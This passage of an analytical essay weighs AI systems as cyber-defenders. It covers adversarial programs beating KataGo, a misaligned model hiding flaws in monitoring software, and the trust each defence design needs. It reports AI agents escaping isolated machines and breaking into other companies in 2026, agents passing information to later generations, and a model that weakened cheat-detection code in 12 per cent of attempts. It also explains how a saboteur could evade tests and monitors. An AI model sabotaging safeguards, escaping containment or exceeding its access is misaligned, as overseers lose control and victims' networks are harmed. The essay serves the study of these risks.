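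AI Now Institute and Anthropic both think human approval is unreliable. Anthropic wants its automatic check to replace most human approvals, while AI Now advises against using AI agents at all for computer defence, national security and critical infrastructure. They are closer on the most dangerous work, since Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working infrastructure themselves.

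Eljan Mahammadli of the vendor Polygraf AI takes a position between them in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He agrees that no model update will fix the weakness, but blames the practice of giving one agent untrusted documents, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems all at once. A hospital could separate these by having the agent examine new software on a disposable machine that holds no passwords and cannot reach the rest of the network. AI Now replies that isolated machines also have flaws, as OpenAI's agents showed in July when they escaped theirs.

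### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

A defender that nobody has hijacked can still lose to an attacker who knows its weaknesses. The clearest evidence comes from KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes other programs trained solely to beat it.

Their first program got KataGo to end the game too early. Training it took only 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, but it worked only when KataGo searched few or no moves ahead. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this mistake and trained a new opponent against that version. The new opponent led KataGo to build a ring of stones and captured the whole ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger in time.

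This second program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14 per cent of KataGo's computing power. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of the games when it examined ten million positions before each move. Yet the winning program was so poor at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. Human experts also learned its method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

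Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Go should be an easy place for such defenses to succeed, because the rules are fixed, the programs already play far better than people, and a novice can learn to avoid the ring trick.

KataGo's developers had tried the simplest repair, adding examples of the trick to its training. The repaired program never lost to the original opponent. But the researchers then trained that opponent further, using 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence had used, and it won 92 per cent of its games against the repaired program. Another opponent found an entirely different trick.

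The researchers next ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat its latest opponent and the opponent then looked for a new way to win. By the end, KataGo beat all the earlier opponents, but the last one won 90 per cent of its games, and still won 42 per cent even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. An opponent from outside the nine rounds won 81 per cent of its games when KataGo examined fewer positions per move, after using less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing power.

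The third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, but the ring trick also beat the new one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a robust Go program may be possible but will probably need significant design changes.

These results partly support LeCun's claim that a specialist can beat a more capable opponent. The winning programs took relatively little compute to train and were bad at nearly everything except beating KataGo. A developer whose model had escaped would still have the original files, so it could train a specialist against them, much as these programs were trained against KataGo. The specialist might work until the escaped model changed itself.

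But KataGo is also a narrow program that is superhuman at its only task, as an ideal narrow defender would be. An attacker with a copy of a company's intrusion detector could practise against it until some form of attack went unnoticed. If the detector catches 99 per cent of ordinary intrusions, the attacker needs only one reliable method from the remaining 1 per cent, which it can then reuse. Whoever can practise against a fixed copy of the other side has the advantage. This favours the attacker, because many security products are for sale and a hospital has no copy of the rogue AI to practise against.

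A second detector helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Different systems can share a weakness. The ring trick, for example, worked on other Go programs without further training. A company should therefore test whether its two detectors fail on the same attacks before relying on the second.

### Sabotage by a misaligned defender

A misaligned AI may have a reason to weaken a safeguard that restricts it. Suppose a developer asks an AI model to maintain the software that monitors the developer's other models, including later versions of the same model. If the model has goals the developer did not intend, effective monitoring makes them harder to achieve. The model could leave a gap that looks like an ordinary programming error, and nobody could tell from the gap alone that it was deliberate.

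A model with flawed training will commit sabotage only if it also has goals beyond its task, understands that the safeguard stands in the way of those goals, and is skilled enough to hide what it is doing. A program that only scans logs for large files probably lacks all three, but a superhuman agent that understands the whole network might have them.

Testing is less effective against sabotage than against accidental mistakes. If a developer's tests cover 95 per cent of what the monitoring software has to do, and mistakes occur at random, the tests will catch about 95 per cent of them. A saboteur that knows the tests can put a flaw in the untested 5 per cent.

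In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment on a model that had learned to cheat in its training after they gave it information about ways to do so. When they asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the code in 12 per cent of attempts. The researchers had set up the conditions for cheating, so the figure does not show how often ordinary models do this. But nobody had told the model to sabotage anything, and the code was the kind of safeguard that would have exposed its cheating.

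The break-ins of 2026 are weaker evidence, because none of the agents involved had the job of guarding a safeguard. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face to misaligned behaviour and later notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that the agents took on different roles and passed information to later generations of agents. Agents that put the group ahead of their own tasks like this would be poor guards over one another. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

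The break-ins by Anthropic's models look more like bad judgement than sabotage. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no sign of its models trying to cheat on their tests. The instructions had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, so it treated real systems as part of the exercise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* still notes a similarity to OpenAI's case, because the model carried on after its own reasoning had identified a problem. A defending AI with this habit could damage the network it protects even if it had no hidden goal.

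### How much trust each design needs

The defences described so far differ greatly in what a hostile AI could do with them. The table starts with the design that needs the least trust.

| Design | What it can do | What people have to trust | What a hostile AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Accept or reject a proof | The checker, the specification and the model of the hardware | Write proved code that exploits a gap in the specification |
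| Flaw-finder whose output people test | Report a flaw and demonstrate it | The test and the isolation of the test machine | Leave some flaws unreported |
| Monitor that can only raise an alarm | Read records of activity and alert staff | Its silence as well as its alarms | Ignore an intruder or exhaust staff with false alarms |
| Agent that can act | Change settings, disconnect machines and delete files | Every action it takes | Carry out the attack itself |

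With the first two designs, a company can use an AI of any skill level without trusting it much, because a simple program checks each proof and people test each reported flaw. If the AI reports no flaws, some may still exist, so the company should keep searching by other means.

A monitor needs more trust because staff assume that all is well when it raises no alarm. If the control room at a power company has seen no alarm all night, nobody will go looking for an intruder. Scientist AI, Bengio's proposed system without goals, is meant to make that assumption safer, but it could still have a blind spot and miss an intruder.

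An agent that can act needs the most trust, even if it is not very clever. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting hospitals and airlines. The update did so much damage because the software had deep access to so many machines, even though it had no hidden goals and nobody had hijacked it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) separates the risk from an agent into the chance that it fails and the damage it could do. Better training has reduced the chance of failure, but the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and receive more access. Suppose one agent looks for software flaws on an isolated test machine. If attackers hijack it in 5 per cent of its jobs, and the company spends $1,000 wiping the machine each time, the expected loss is $50 per job. Suppose a second agent controls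 the working network. If attackers hijack it one-fiftieth as often, in 0.1 per cent of its jobs, but each hijacking costs $10 million, the expected loss is $10,000 per job, which is 200 times as much.

A company can easily misjudge which design it is using. Users of the agents in AI Now's study, for example, wanted a tool to find flaws, but the agents could act on the users' own machines when running in a mode that let them approve their own actions.

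The AI's skill still matters, because a more capable AI may be better at escaping from a test machine, persuading the staff who read its reports or hiding a flaw inside a useful repair. Restrictions keep the need for trust low only while they hold, and they may not hold once the AI's capability passes Carlsmith's sweet spot. Vermeer doubted that people could restrain a hunter/killer AI without making it useless, because it would need both great skill and the freedom to delete files around the world.

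### What would settle the dispute

Evaluators could measure the risk of hijacking by giving the same model each of the last three jobs in the table and inviting independent teams to attack it for several months. The teams would need to adapt their attacks to the model, whereas Anthropic's test used ready-made ones. If they regularly hijacked the model but could do little harm unless it was free to act, Mahammadli would be right that separation is the answer. If they often got from the test machine into the wider network, AI Now's advice to keep agents out of critical infrastructure would look much stronger.

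Go remains a useful early test for blind spots. If researchers built a Go program that newly trained opponents could not beat, even with as much computing power as the defence had used, they would have good reason for optimism. They would then have to repeat the result on a computer network, where the attacker has many more possible moves.

Whether an AI would sabotage its work is the hardest question to settle, because a misaligned AI might behave well until the stakes are high. If an AI did honest work on a safeguard in each of 300 independent trials, evaluators could be fairly confident that it sabotages fewer than 1 per cent of such trials. They could extend this conclusion to real work only if the AI could not tell the trials from real work. A reliable method for reading a model's goals from its internal workings would provide much better evidence, but nobody has one yet.

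Governments may need such evidence before they let the same AI defend networks in several countries. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that rival countries could use a mutually trusted AI system to evaluate each other's models without revealing secrets. They think developers could probably make AI systems of the time follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate a treaty, after a few years of research. They warn that doing this for much more capable systems may be as hard as solving alignment.
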